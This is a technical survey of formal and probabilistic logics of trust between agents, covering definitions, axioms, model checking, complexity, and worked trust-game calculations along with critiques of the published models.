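The logic has an axiom that agents who can do something and intend to do it now will do it. Together with the definition of trust, this implies that if Dana trusts the robot, she believes that it is going to deliver and that the medicine will arrive. The axiom is reasonable for a machine executing its plan but doubtful for people. Castelfranchi and Falcone had a separate condition that the trustee will not waver, whereas the axiom makes wavering impossible.

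By another theorem, Dana trusts the robot if and only if she believes that she trusts it. In this logic, nobody can trust without being aware of it, because agents are assumed always to know their own beliefs and choices. But people sometimes discover how much they trusted a colleague only when the colleague lets them down.

Small choices about how a logic handles time also change what trust means. Suppose Dana wants soup at some point and ice cream at some point, and believes the robot will bring both in one trip. She trusts it to bring soup and trusts it to bring ice cream. In the 2010 logic, it does not follow that she trusts it to bring both at once, because she never had that goal. It does follow in a closely related logic by Demolombe and Lorini, where goals concern only the next moment.

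So far Dana trusts the robot only while she wants medicine, which Herzig, Lorini and colleagues call *occurrent* trust. They also define *dispositional* trust, which covers goals she might have one day. *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, their first version from 2008, attaches a condition to each belief. In its example, a seller can ship a product if they have some address for the buyer, even a wrong one. Shipping it will get it to the buyer if the address is right and the postal service is not on strike. The seller might intend to ship it once they believe that the buyer has paid. A buyer who wants the product and believes that all these conditions hold has occurrent trust in the seller.

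Herzig and colleagues note that this definition does not guarantee that the conditions can ever hold at the same time. Suppose a robot accepts orders only at night, when it is always on its charger and unable to move. Dana could have dispositional trust in it even though she knows it will never deliver anything. An extra clause fixes this. A fleet operator would want that clause because a requirement on a robot normally has to cover future orders.

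In *A minimal logic of trust*, Herzig later called this whole family of logics, including the 2010 logic, "highly complex" and noted that they have few formal results. The minimal logic describes the world as a list of yes-or-no facts. Each agent controls some facts and attempts to change some, and a fact changes when an agent who controls it attempts to change it. The robot can deliver if it controls "the medicine is at the door", and it is willing if it attempts to make that true. If the belief operators are left out, the memory needed to decide whether a formula can be true grows only polynomially with the formula's length, and Herzig conjectures that adding belief does not make the problem harder. This simplicity rules out goals about beliefs, so the logic cannot express that Dana wants to know where the robot is.

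The minimal logic also defines two failures of trust. Dana *distrusts* the robot if she believes it could get her the medicine but is unwilling to. She *mistrusts* it if she lacks the combination of beliefs that trust requires, which Herzig describes as a form of ignorance. But suppose she has just watched a wheel come off and believes the robot is unable, rather than unwilling, to get the medicine. The formulas classify this attitude as mistrust too, even though she is not ignorant.

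### Trust as a primitive operator

A logic can also give trust its own operator and state rules for it, without defining trust in terms of other concepts. Churn-Jung Liau did this in 2003 with a logic of belief, information and trust. Under its central axiom, if Dana believes that the robot has told her φ, and she trusts the robot about φ, then she believes φ. Robert Demolombe's graded trust, by contrast, reduces trust to beliefs of varying strength, as Singh (2011) points out in *Trust as Dependence*.

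Singh argues that definitions in terms of beliefs and plans assume more about agents than is often true. A system might connect a driver, an insurer, a call centre and a garage, and its designer cannot inspect what each of them believes. The designer can still record that the driver trusts the garage to repair the car if the driver brings it in. Singh writes this as

T(driver, garage; bring, repair),

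with a condition followed by an expected result, and proposes 21 rules, or postulates, for such formulas. One of them ends trust when its object is achieved, so after the repair the driver no longer trusts the garage to repair the car. Another forbids trusting someone both to do a thing and to prevent it.

Singh's model lists which results the truster expects from the trustee under each condition. The trust operator does not obey any of these postulates automatically. Each postulate restricts the list, so a designer can drop one that does not suit the system. This matters for the postulate of "well-placed trust", which requires that whatever someone trusts another to do, with no conditions left, happens. That is a sensible requirement for a payment system, though it would be absurd as a claim about people.

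Another postulate can lead to unwarranted trust. If Dana trusts the robot to make delivery 1 and trusts it to make delivery 2, then she trusts it to make both. Applied repeatedly, this means that if she trusts it to make each of its next 100 deliveries, she trusts it to make all 100. But if each delivery succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 0.37. The belief operator has the same problem, because an agent who believes two things separately also believes them together. This is one reason to put probabilities into the operators, as Huang and Kwiatkowska did.

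Whether to define trust or treat it as primitive depends partly on what one wants to find out. With a definition, an engineer can identify which belief is missing when Dana refuses to rely on the robot, but must accept every assumption of the logic of belief. A primitive operator requires fewer assumptions, but only the axioms connect it to Dana's mind, so a system can satisfy all of Singh's postulates without representing anything she thinks.

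### Trust in data

People and machines also trust sources of information. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) begins with a tweet that hackers posted from the Associated Press account on 23 April 2013, reporting two explosions at the White House. Within two minutes the S&P 500 share index fell by 0.95%, or $136.5 billion, and one trader blamed programs that trade automatically on news.

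The example has three possible worlds. In the first, the White House is safe and the tweet is about a wedding. In the second, the White House is safe but the tweet falsely reports explosions. In the third, the explosions are real and the tweet reports them. The tweet is trustworthy in the first and third worlds. The second is the actual world.

Before the tweet appears, a program that trusts the account considers the two trustworthy worlds, and it has no belief about explosions because they happen in only one of those worlds. Once the tweet is public, the program can rule out the world with the wedding. It also rules out the world with the false report, because it trusts the tweet. Only the world with real explosions remains, so the program believes the economy is about to decline and starts selling.

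In general, someone who trusts the data T and has the data X believes φ if φ is true in every world where T is trustworthy and that matches the actual world on X and on everything public. This defines belief in terms of trust, the reverse of Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, in which trust is made up of beliefs. The logic is dynamic because it has an operator for what becomes true after an announcement. This operator can express, for example, that the hackers knew in advance what people who trust the Associated Press would believe after the tweet.

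One of its axioms is that anyone who trusts T believes that beliefs based on T are true. This describes the trading programs well, but not a reader who relies on a news agency while allowing for the occasional mistake. If someone trusts two sources that contradict each other, there is no possible world in which both are trustworthy, so the person believes every statement, including contradictions. Jiang and colleagues leave open how such a person should revise their trust. They prove that their axioms yield exactly the formulas that are true in all models of the logic, and they give an algorithm that checks a formula in polynomial time.

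### Does trust pass from one agent to the next?

Suppose Dana trusts a pharmacy to deliver her medicine, and the pharmacy trusts the robot to carry it. The 2010 definition does not imply that Dana trusts the robot. She may never have heard of it, and so have no beliefs about what it can do. Deriving her trust would require the additional factual assumption that she shares the pharmacy's beliefs about robots.

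Under Singh's postulate for this case, Dana trusts the *team* of the pharmacy and the robot if her side of the bargain is enough to set the robot's task in motion and the robot's success is enough to fulfill the pharmacy's promise. This is weaker than trusting the robot, and more believable, because she can expect a delivery from the two of them without any opinion about how they share the work. Even rules about teams have exceptions. In Singh's example, you can trust a friend to take your side in a dispute, but not against the friend's employer.

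Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues, in *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a different premise:

T(Dana, pharmacy, T(pharmacy, robot, deliver)) → PT(Dana, robot, deliver).

Here Dana trusts the pharmacy to bring it about that the pharmacy trusts the robot, which means she trusts the pharmacy to choose the courier as well as to supply the medicine. This stronger premise is an improvement because someone can trust a pharmacist to fill a prescription and still doubt the pharmacist's judgement of robots. The conclusion uses a separate operator, PT, for *propagated* trust.

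These axioms differ on how people extend trust to strangers. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one over another, and each might be right for some relationships. An engineer who picks one is making an assumption about the users, and the conclusions of any proof that relies on it are only as reliable as that assumption.

### Trust in an existing model checker

To check trust automatically, Drawel and colleagues added it to computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic that can also distinguish what happens on *some* future path from what happens on *all* of them. In their models, each agent stores a value for every other agent. For Dana and the robot, a state is *accessible* if the system can reach it from the present state and Dana's value for the robot is the same in both. Dana trusts the robot to bring about φ if φ holds in every accessible state other than the present one.

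This definition contains no beliefs or intentions. If Dana's value for the robot changes at the next step and never returns to what it was, no other state is accessible, so she counts as trusting the robot both to deliver and not to deliver. This violates Singh's postulates.

An earlier version of the logic also required φ to be false now, following Singh's rule that trust ends once its object is achieved. Drawel and colleagues found that this led to a paradox in which, if Dana trusts the robot to deliver, she also trusts it to bring about that she no longer trusts it to deliver. The requirement also blocked propagated trust, because Dana could not trust the pharmacy to trust the robot if the pharmacy already did. Drawel and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement. Agents now trust each other to bring about things that are true anyway, such as 2 + 2 = 4, but Drawel and colleagues consider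 this less important in practice.

They also define two kinds of group trust. *Everyone trust* means each member of a group trusts the agent. *Distributed trust* combines what each member separately trusts the agent to do. If one buyer trusts a seller to deliver, and another trusts the seller to send a receipt if it delivers, together they have distributed trust that the seller will send a receipt.

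Drawel and colleagues define propagated trust using chains of accessible states, from Dana through any intermediaries to the robot, and require φ at the end of *every* chain. The axiom above concerns only the chain through the pharmacy. If Dana is also linked to the robot through a broker, and that chain ends in a state without a delivery, the premise can be true while the conclusion is false. The axiom therefore does not hold under the printed definition. Requiring φ along only one chain would repair it, but then a single careless intermediary would be enough to create trust. Choosing between these definitions again depends on knowing whether people need only one recommendation or need all of them to agree.

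To check the formulas, Drawel and colleagues translate them into ordinary CTL. Wherever one state is accessible from another, the translation inserts an extra state between them, labeled with the truster and trustee. "Dana trusts the robot to bring about φ" becomes "whenever the next state carries the label for Dana and the robot, φ holds in the state after it". Another label stops the ordinary temporal operators from passing through the extra states. The translated model is less than three times as large as the original, and the translated formulas are checked against it with NuSMV, an existing model checker.

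If every state is listed explicitly, the translation allows trust to be checked in time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, as in plain CTL. Engineers usually describe a system as several programs running side by side, and the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of programs. For such descriptions, checking is PSPACE-complete, which means it can be done with polynomial memory but probably not in polynomial time. Deciding whether *any* model satisfies a formula is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. Each of these last two problems has the same complexity in plain CTL.

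Drawel and colleagues tested the tool on a protocol for orders between buyers and sellers, using a computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Agents | Reachable states | Time (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 13,750 | 0.09 | 39 |
| 33 | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 0.41 | 848 |
| 66 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1,841 | 2,378 |

Checking more than two quadrillion states in half an hour is impressive, and it suggests that size need not prevent anyone from checking trust formulas. But the example formula is weak. It requires only that the system can reach a state in which every member of a group trusts the seller to make delivery *possible*. A buyer who has paid would want the delivery to happen.

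### Building up trust in Event-B

In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) used theorem proving instead. They study what they call *actual trust*, which depends on what an agent can do now rather than on its record. For example, a delivery vehicle with an excellent record may have too little charge to deliver today's groceries.

Event-B is a method for developing a model in stages. A model has variables, events that change them, *guards* that say when an event may happen, and *invariants* that must always hold. The engineer starts with a simple model and refines it by adding detail, and proves at each stage that the new version is consistent with the old one. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah's model has an event that records that a truster trusts a set of trustees with a task. It has three levels:

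1. **Ability.** The trustees can do the task.
2. **Knowledge.** The truster is fully aware of the trustees' abilities.
3. **Commitment.** The trustees have committed themselves to doing the task for this truster.

The model uses public commitments in place of intentions, partly because full access to an agent's intentions would conflict with privacy. This avoids some of the difficulty of attributing intentions to a machine, since an engineer can check whether a vehicle has accepted a job. However, the model treats a commitment as either true or false, so it doesn't distinguish a vehicle that has promised to come within ten minutes from one that has promised to come if nothing more urgent turns up.

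Rodin, the software for Event-B, automatically proved that the event preserves two invariants. The first is that no agent trusts itself with a task. The second rules out "trust deadlock" by requiring that, for every truster and every task, there is a set of trustees who can do the task. In the refined version, the truster must also know the trustees' abilities and have their commitment.

Both proofs are fairly easy. The model divides all agents into trusters and trustees with no overlap, so no agent can trust itself. The same division excludes the pharmacy, which trusts the robot and is trusted by Dana. The event cannot cause deadlock because it only adds trust relations, so it never removes one that the invariant requires. An event that drains a vehicle's battery would be harder to handle, because it could leave a task with no agent able to do it.

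The commitment level has a more serious fault. As printed, the model records commitments only for trust relations that already exist, but the event that adds a relation requires a commitment first, so it can never add a new one. Recording commitments for every possible combination of truster, trustees and task would solve this. Running the model on a few example vehicles might have exposed the problem, since no vehicle would ever gain anyone's trust at that level. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah explain that their model can be model-checked in this way, but omit their experience of doing so for lack of space.

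A proof in any of these systems shows that a definition is consistent or that something follows from it. An engineer can therefore discover, before building anything, that a definition lets Dana trust a robot both to deliver and not to deliver. But a proof is not evidence that people's trust consists of these beliefs, or that it passes along chains as an axiom requires. Herzig recalls that experts judged many contact-tracing apps trustworthy on privacy during the COVID-19 pandemic, but many citizens still did not trust them. The 2010 formula allows several explanations, and someone would have to ask people which is correct: they may have doubted that the apps could protect their data, doubted that the apps were meant to protect it, or not wanted what the apps offered.

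## Probabilistic logic: computing one agent's trust in another

In the logics above, Dana either trusts the robot or she doesn't. Usually the degree of trust matters, and the example of the 100 deliveries showed that an all-or-nothing logic handles small doubts badly. Probabilistic rational temporal logic (PRTL*) represents trust as a number and computes it from a model of what each agent wants, intends and can observe. In 2017, Huang and Kwiatkowska introduced a version limited to one agent's beliefs. In 2019, Huang and colleagues published the full version, which also covers beliefs about other agents' beliefs and trust.

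Both versions express the competence and disposition beliefs from Castelfranchi and Falcone's model as operators, *competence trust* and *disposition trust*, for a truster A and a trustee B.

### The trust game

Huang and colleagues explain the logic with a game. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. Alice can withhold her money, which ends the game, or invest it with Bob, who turns the combined $15 into $40. Bob then shares the $40 equally or keeps all of it.

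| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice invests** | Alice $20, Bob $20 | Alice $0, Bob $40 |
| **Alice withholds** | Alice $10, Bob $5 | Alice $10, Bob $5 |

Games like this go back to *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, a 1995 paper by the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe. In the standard form, the first player has $10 and can send any part of it to a stranger, who receives three times that amount and decides how much to send back. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) uses this form with language models. The all-or-nothing version with Alice and Bob comes from a 2016 talk by the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers.

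If both players care only about money, Bob keeps the $40. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, so they end up with $10 and $5 when they could have had $20 each. But most human players do invest, as Huang and Kwiatkowska point out.

Kuipers explained this by changing the payoffs. Bob gains the equivalent of $5 if he earns Alice's trust by sharing and loses the equivalent of $20 if he destroys it by keeping the money. Sharing is now worth $25 to him and keeping is worth $20, so Alice can safely invest. This works only because the two adjustments add up to more than the extra $20 Bob would make by keeping everything, and nothing in the game determines their size. The old outcome remains a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone, but it now depends on Bob planning to keep money that he would in fact share if Alice invested.

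PRTL* keeps the dollar amounts unchanged and models the reasons for each agent's decision. Bob's decision depends on what he believes about Alice, and hers can depend on how much she trusts him.

Alice might also invest out of generosity, without trusting Bob. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* includes a variant in which the stranger cannot send anything back. Someone who sends $6 in the ordinary game and $2 in that variant presumably sent the extra $4 hoping for a return.

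### A game whose players have minds

The model starts as a *stochastic multiplayer game*, a Markov decision process in which several agents make choices. It consists of agents, states, actions for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once every agent has acted. The probabilities can represent occasional component failures or the weather. Agents normally act at the same time, but a modeller can make them take turns by giving every agent but one a "silent" action that does nothing.

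Each state also contains every agent's goals and intention. Goals are abstract attitudes such as selflessness or a taste for risk, and an agent can have several, even inconsistent ones. An intention is a plan to which the agent has committed itself. An agent has only one at a time, and the model identifies it with a strategy for choosing actions. In the trust game each player has one of two goals:

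| Player and goal | What the player does |
|---|---|
| Alice, active | Invests with probability 9/10 |
| Alice, passive | Invests with probability 3/10 |
| Bob, investor | Shares if his belief that Alice is active exceeds 0.7, and otherwise keeps the money |
| Bob, opportunist | Keeps the money |

The model now has two kinds of transition. A *temporal* transition is an event in the world, such as Alice handing over $10. A *cognitive* transition is a change in an agent's mental state, such as Bob deciding to share.

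For each agent, the model distinguishes the intentions that the rules permit from those the agent might actually adopt. The rules permit Bob to intend either to share or to keep, regardless of his goal. But an opportunist will adopt only the intention to keep, and an investor who is sure enough about Alice will adopt only the intention to share. Competence trust depends on the permitted intentions, and disposition trust depends on the ones Bob might adopt.

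A long game has too many possible histories for the modeller to write down Bob's intention after each one, so the modeller attaches a condition, or *guard*, to each intention. An algorithm then uses the guards to work out what Bob intends at each point. The guard on sharing is the formula B>0.7(Bob, Alice is active), where B is the belief operator. Guards can refer to trust as well as belief, so an agent's trust can change what it does, which is the main reason to include trust in a model of behaviour.

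Alice and Bob see each other's moves but not each other's goals or intentions. They remember everything they have seen, including how many steps have passed. Each also needs some initial opinion of the other. Huang and colleagues supply this with *preference functions*, a slightly misleading name because these contain no likes or dislikes. They are prior probabilities, which might come from experience or social norms, and a modeller with no information can make them uniform. In the example:

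- Bob thinks that Alice is active with probability 2/3 and passive with probability 1/3.
- Alice thinks that Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist.
- Alice thinks that an investor would share with probability 3/4 and that an opportunist would never share.

### What Bob learns from an investment

An active Alice is three times as likely to invest as a passive one, so an investment is evidence that she is active. Bayes' rule changes Bob's belief from 2/3 to

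(2/3 × 9/10) / (2/3 × 9/10 + 1/3 × 3/10) = 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7.

If she withholds, his belief falls to

(2/3 × 1/10) / (2/3 × 1/10 + 1/3 × 7/10) = 2/9.

Bob's prior of 0.67 is just below his threshold of 0.7. Alice's investment raises his estimate to 0.86, so he shares if he is an investor.

Some of the figures Huang and colleagues give for this example are inconsistent. In one place they give Bob's initial belief that Alice is passive as 1/2, although they give 2/3 for active and the two must add up to 1. Elsewhere they swap the priors, so that Alice is active with probability 1/3, and leave that belief unchanged after she moves. The priors used here also appear in Huang's lecture slides, *Verification of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2017).

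The swap changes Bob's decision. With a prior of 1/3, an investment would raise his belief only to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and he would keep the money. An investor shares only if his prior exceeds 7/16, or about 0.44. If the threshold were 0.9 instead of 0.7, even the correct prior of 2/3 would be too low. So whoever picks the prior and the threshold largely decides how Bob treats Alice.

The players can also assign different probabilities to the same outcome without either being mistaken, because they have different information. Before she moves, an active Alice gives a probability of 1/2 × 9/10 × 3/4, or about 0.34, to both players finishing with $20. If Bob is an investor, he gives this outcome a probability of 0.7, because he knows that he will share if she invests.

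### Competence, disposition and plain belief

Let *h* be a history that fits everything A has observed, *b*(*h*) the probability that A gives to it, and Pr(ψ | *h*, *x*) the probability that ψ comes true if B adopts intention *x* after *h*. Then

competence trust = Σ *b*(*h*) × max Pr(ψ | *h*, *x*), over the intentions *x* that the rules permit B,

disposition trust = Σ *b*(*h*) × min Pr(ψ | *h*, *x*), over the intentions *x* that B might really adopt.

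Competence trust is based on the best that B could do in each history, and disposition trust on the worst that B might do. Both weight the results by A's belief. The formula CT≥0.9(A, B, ψ) is true if A's competence trust in B to achieve ψ is at least 0.9, and DT≥0.9(A, B, ψ) is defined the same way for disposition trust.

These definitions assume that an agent's mental state determines its next action. This isn't true of Alice in the trust game, who sometimes withholds even when she is active, but Huang and colleagues explain that the calculations are easy to adapt. In the general definition, agents may still have a choice of actions, in which case the calculation assumes that A does everything possible to achieve ψ and everyone else does everything possible to prevent it.

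After Alice has invested, how much does she trust Bob to share?

| | If Bob is an investor (1/2) | If Bob is an opportunist (1/2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competence trust** | 1, because he can share | 1, because he can share | 1 |
| **Disposition trust** | 1, because he will share | 0, because he will keep | 1/2 |
| **Plain belief** | 3/4, by Alice's estimate | 0 | 3/8 |

Competence trust is 1 because nothing prevents Bob from sharing, whether he is an investor or an opportunist. Disposition trust is lower because an opportunist won't share. The printed calculation mistakenly assigns 1 to the opportunist and 0 to the investor, but the result is the same because Alice thinks the two are equally likely. If she were 80% sure that Bob was an investor, the mistake would give a disposition trust of 0.2 instead of 0.8.

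Plain belief is the lowest of the three, even though disposition trust is a worst case. Disposition trust is the worst case over only the intentions that Bob might actually adopt, and an investor who has just received Alice's money can adopt only one. Alice doesn't know this and thinks an investor has a 1/4 chance of keeping the money, and that doubt lowers her plain belief.

This difference could change Alice's decision. If Bob shares with probability *p*, investing brings her 20*p* dollars on average, compared with $10 if she withholds, so she breaks even at *p* = 1/2. Her disposition trust would make her indifferent about investing. Her plain belief of 3/8 makes the investment worth only $7.50, so she should keep her money. For predicting what Alice does, 3/8 is the better number because it is based only on what she knows.

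Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic for A to use B's intention strategy, which A generally can't observe. They describe an alternative that uses A's own estimate of B's intentions, which gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 in the trust game. They keep the simpler definition partly because the alternative complicates statements about one agent's belief about another's trust. To estimate how much Alice trusts him, Bob would need a prior about *her* prior about him, and they preferred to avoid this complication at an early stage.

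The alternative also has a drawback, since in this game it makes disposition trust equal to belief. Williamson's objection that "trust" adds nothing to a probability then applies again. The published definition keeps trust separate from belief, but partly by giving Alice access to Bob's mind. Similarly, Huang and colleagues prove that if A can observe everything, belief is just probability, competence trust means that B could adopt an intention that achieves the task, and disposition trust means that every intention B might adopt achieves it.

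Disposition trust takes no account of how likely each intention is, which could easily mislead an engineer. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that an investor intended to keep the money, Alice's disposition trust would drop from 1/2 to 0, because it depends on his worst possible intention. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give each agent one possible intention at a time, or only a few, but a second intention is enough to cause this problem.

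Statements that trust is *at most* some level can also mislead, because their definitions swap the best and worst cases. CT≤0(Alice, Bob, Bob shares) is true if Bob has some permitted intention under which he certainly doesn't share. He has one, so the formula is true, even though CT≥1(Alice, Bob, Bob shares) is also true. An engineer who wants an alarm when competence trust falls below 0.3 should therefore write ¬CT≥0.3, because CT<0.3 would set off the alarm for any trustee that is capable of failing.

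### Dependence, overtrust and repeated play

Two more operators represent Castelfranchi and Falcone's idea that the truster needs the trustee. In the 2019 version, A *strongly depends* on B at a given level if either A's plain belief in ψ or A's competence trust in B reaches that level, but not both. At a level of 0.6, Alice strongly depends on Bob because her belief is only 3/8 and her competence trust in him is 1. *Weak dependence* compares what B is likely to do with the best that A could do alone.

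Huang and Kwiatkowska's 2017 definition of dependence required disposition trust to reach the given level. Alice's disposition trust is only 1/2, so under that definition she would not depend on Bob at level 0.6. The later definition is closer to ordinary usage, in which a patient depends on the only surgeon in town even if the surgeon refuses to operate.

The 2017 paper also has a formula for overtrust. Suppose an agency has examined Bob's investment record and given him a trust value of 0.4. Then DT>0.4(Alice, Bob, Bob is an investor) is true if Alice trusts him more than the rating justifies, which she does with a prior of 1/2. Here trust and trustworthiness are on the same scale, as they were in the contract account. The 0.4 comes from outside the logic, so the verdict is only as reliable as the agency's rating. That number also makes sense mainly as a rate among people with records like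 Bob's, because Bob himself either is an investor or isn't.

Operators can be nested. The formula B≥0.7(Bob, DT≥0.5(Alice, Bob, Bob shares)) means that Bob is at least 70% sure that Alice's trust in his sharing is at least 0.5. A car could use a formula like this to reason about its passenger's trust and act to maintain it.

When the players meet repeatedly, trust can change with experience. If Bob shares once, Alice knows that he is an investor, because she thinks an opportunist never shares, and her disposition trust for a similar second round rises from 1/2 to 1. If he keeps the money, the probability that he is an investor falls to (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/5. If Alice thought that opportunists sometimes share to lure people in, her trust would rise more gradually when Bob shares.

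Huang and Kwiatkowska suggest that Alice could guard her own decision in the same way, for example by investing only if her disposition trust is at least 0.7. With the priors above, she would never invest, so she would never see Bob share and her trust would stay at 1/2. To start investing, she would need a more optimistic prior, a lower threshold or some experience from elsewhere.

### Why no algorithm can check every formula

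One can compute all of this by hand in the trust game, but Huang and colleagues prove that model checking PRTL* is *undecidable* in general, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every model and formula, even with unlimited time and memory. This holds even when the formula concerns only one agent's beliefs and the guards have no effect. Working out agents' intentions from their guards is also undecidable.

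The difficulty comes from beliefs that depend on an unlimited history. Imagine that Alice and Bob play round after round and that Alice's goal never changes. Bob starts with odds of 2 to 1 that she is active. Every investment multiplies the odds by 3 and every refusal divides them by 7, so after *i* investments and *r* refusals they are

2 × 3^*i* / 7^*r*.

Different pairs of *i* and *r* always give different odds. A game with a few physical states therefore has infinitely many belief states, and a model checker cannot list them all.

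Infinity alone doesn't make a problem undecidable, and this game can be analysed by hand. The undecidability proof uses *probabilistic automata*, machines that read a string of letters and move at random between states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can always decide whether some string brings such a machine into an accepting state with at least a given probability. An agent's belief changes with each observation in much the same way as the machine's distribution over states changes with each letter. Huang and colleagues show that an algorithm for PRTL* would also solve the automata problem, so no such algorithm can exist.

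They then look for parts of the logic that an algorithm can handle, and find three.

| Fragment | What an engineer can write | Main restrictions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Statements about a fixed number of steps, including nested trust | No "until", "always" or "eventually"; limited nesting | At most exponential time; PSPACE-hard |
| PRTL₁* | Statements about the unlimited future | One truster; no nesting; no probabilities attached to statements about trust; guards have no effect; trust must be stable | PSPACE-complete |
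| PQRTL₁* | "Once ψ is true, then with a given probability A eventually has complete trust in ψ" | Only that pattern, with trust of exactly 1; once true, ψ stays true | Polynomial time |

*PSPACE-hard* means at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory.

The requirement that a passenger's trust never fall below some level contains "always", so it belongs in PRTL₁*. That fragment excludes most of what makes trust interesting. Guards have no effect in it, so a passenger whose trust collapses cannot respond by taking the wheel. It also does not allow probabilities to be attached to statements about trust, so an engineer cannot allow for rare exceptions by writing "with probability at least 0.95, trust never falls below 0.5".

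The stability condition is a bigger problem, because it requires a statement about trust to have the same truth value whenever the truster considers the same states possible. In the repeated game, Bob's belief that Alice is active is 6/7 after one investment and 18/19 after two. He considers the same two kinds of Alice possible both times, but "Bob's belief is at least 0.9" is false after the first investment and true after the second. The model therefore breaks the condition, as will many others in which trust builds gradually through experience.

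PQRTL₁* turned out to be easier to check than its inventors expected. It would suit a requirement such as "once the parcel has arrived, the customer will, with probability at least 0.99, eventually be certain that it has." This makes the logic useful for designing notifications but too narrow for most questions about trust, because few people trust a car completely and calibrated trust usually shouldn't be complete.

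BPRTL* is the most promising of the three, and the one Huang and colleagues propose to implement. It still supports guards and lets trust grow or shrink by degrees, and a requirement that covers only the next ten junctions may be enough for a particular journey. The algorithm expands the model until each state contains everything that every agent has observed so far, then evaluates trust state by state. This expansion takes a lot of computation. A round of the trust game has three visible outcomes (Alice withholds, Bob shares or Bob keeps), so 20 rounds have about 3.5 billion possible histories.

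The problem might be easier if agents could forget. Agents in PRTL* have perfect memory, which is unrealistic for people, and Huang and colleagues expect the problem to become decidable if agents discard old enough memories. There is some support for this from Probabilistic ATL, a related logic that expresses what groups of agents can bring about but has no trust operators. In *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*, Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024) prove that formulas of Probabilistic ATL can be checked in exponential time when agents have imperfect information and choose their actions without using any memory. A theory of trust needs some memory, because a passenger without any would treat every stopped truck as the first. A passenger who remembers the last few trucks would be more realistic, and would still have only finitely many recent histories.

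### What the translation leaves out

Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply ability by intention. PRTL* improves on this by keeping competence and disposition separate. It also doesn't need to assume that ability and willingness are independent, because the truster has one belief about whole histories, in which the two can be related in any way.

Huang and colleagues explicitly leave out fulfilment, the belief that the goal will come about thanks to the trustee. Suppose Dana's delivery robot has lost its wheels, but her neighbour is certain to bring her medicine. If ψ is "Dana has the medicine", her competence trust in the robot is 1, because she will have the medicine whatever the robot intends. The dependence operator does handle this case, since Dana already believes she will get the medicine and so doesn't depend on the robot. An engineer can also choose a narrower ψ, such as "the robot delivers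 the medicine", but has to think of doing so, because the trust operators don't include who brings the result about.

The trust operator also leaves out the truster's goal. One of Huang and colleagues' sample formulas is DT≥0.9(Alice, Bob, Bob eventually keeps the money), which they describe as Alice trusting Bob to keep the money for himself. People wouldn't ordinarily call that trust, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's account excludes it because Alice doesn't want the result. The logic has a goal operator, but it means that something holds however an agent's goals might change, not that the agent wants it. A modeller could add a proposition for "Alice wants this" and include it in each formula by hand.

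The trust operators also contain no measure of what the truster could lose. Alice's disposition trust would still be 1/2 if she were investing her house. The stakes affect only the threshold at which she trusts enough to act, which the modeller has to supply. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* includes another version of the game that shows how much this threshold can vary. A player who doesn't trust gets $10, while one who does gets $15 if the other player proves trustworthy and $8 otherwise. The break-even probability is then only 2/7, compared with 1/2 for Alice. The game also suggests a way to measure thresholds. Players learn the probability that the other player will cooperate, then say whether they would trust. Asking the same person at several probabilities would show roughly where they change their mind.

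The priors also need a source. Huang and colleagues suggest that "trust sensors", which try to detect trust from brain activity and the skin's electrical conductance, could supply them and help to validate the model. Modelers would first have to convert a sensor reading into a probability that Bob is an investor, and the logic includes no method for this.

### Tools and people

Neither version of PRTL* came with software. The 2017 paper lists a tool as future work, and the 2019 paper describes a model checker as the natural next step. No one seems to have published a model checker for the logic since.

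Researchers have built tools for other logics with degrees of trust. *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time* (Drawel, Bentahar and Qu, 2020) implements a model-checking algorithm and tests it on a health-care scenario. *Quantitative Group Trust* (Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki, 2022) extends the approach to trust within groups and translates its formulas so that an existing algorithm can check them. A checker for the bounded part of PRTL* is therefore fairly likely to be feasible. However, these logics come from the tradition in which trust depends on values stored by each agent, whereas in PRTL* calculating beliefs takes the most computation.

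The Oxford work moved from proof towards simulation. In his doctoral thesis, *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*, deposited in 2022, Olejnik developed a new kind of game in which agents have mental as well as physical goals. They tend to choose actions with higher expected utility but make mistakes, as people do. An agent's utility includes its own emotions and those of others, and agents use mental shortcuts to estimate what they can't observe. He implemented the model in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models. The program can simulate how agents will behave or infer what an agent is like from data. Unlike model checking, simulation can't guarantee that trust will never fall below a given level, but this approach lets the modeller learn some of the numbers that someone has to invent when using PRTL*.

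Olejnik also tested the model on people, who played the trust game against a bot and were randomly assigned to be investor or recipient. His program predicted their behavior about as well as the best existing methods, and in some circumstances better. This is decent evidence that a model built from beliefs and goals can predict reliance on a machine. It doesn't validate the operators of PRTL*, because a model can predict that people will invest without its trust variable matching any mental state they have.

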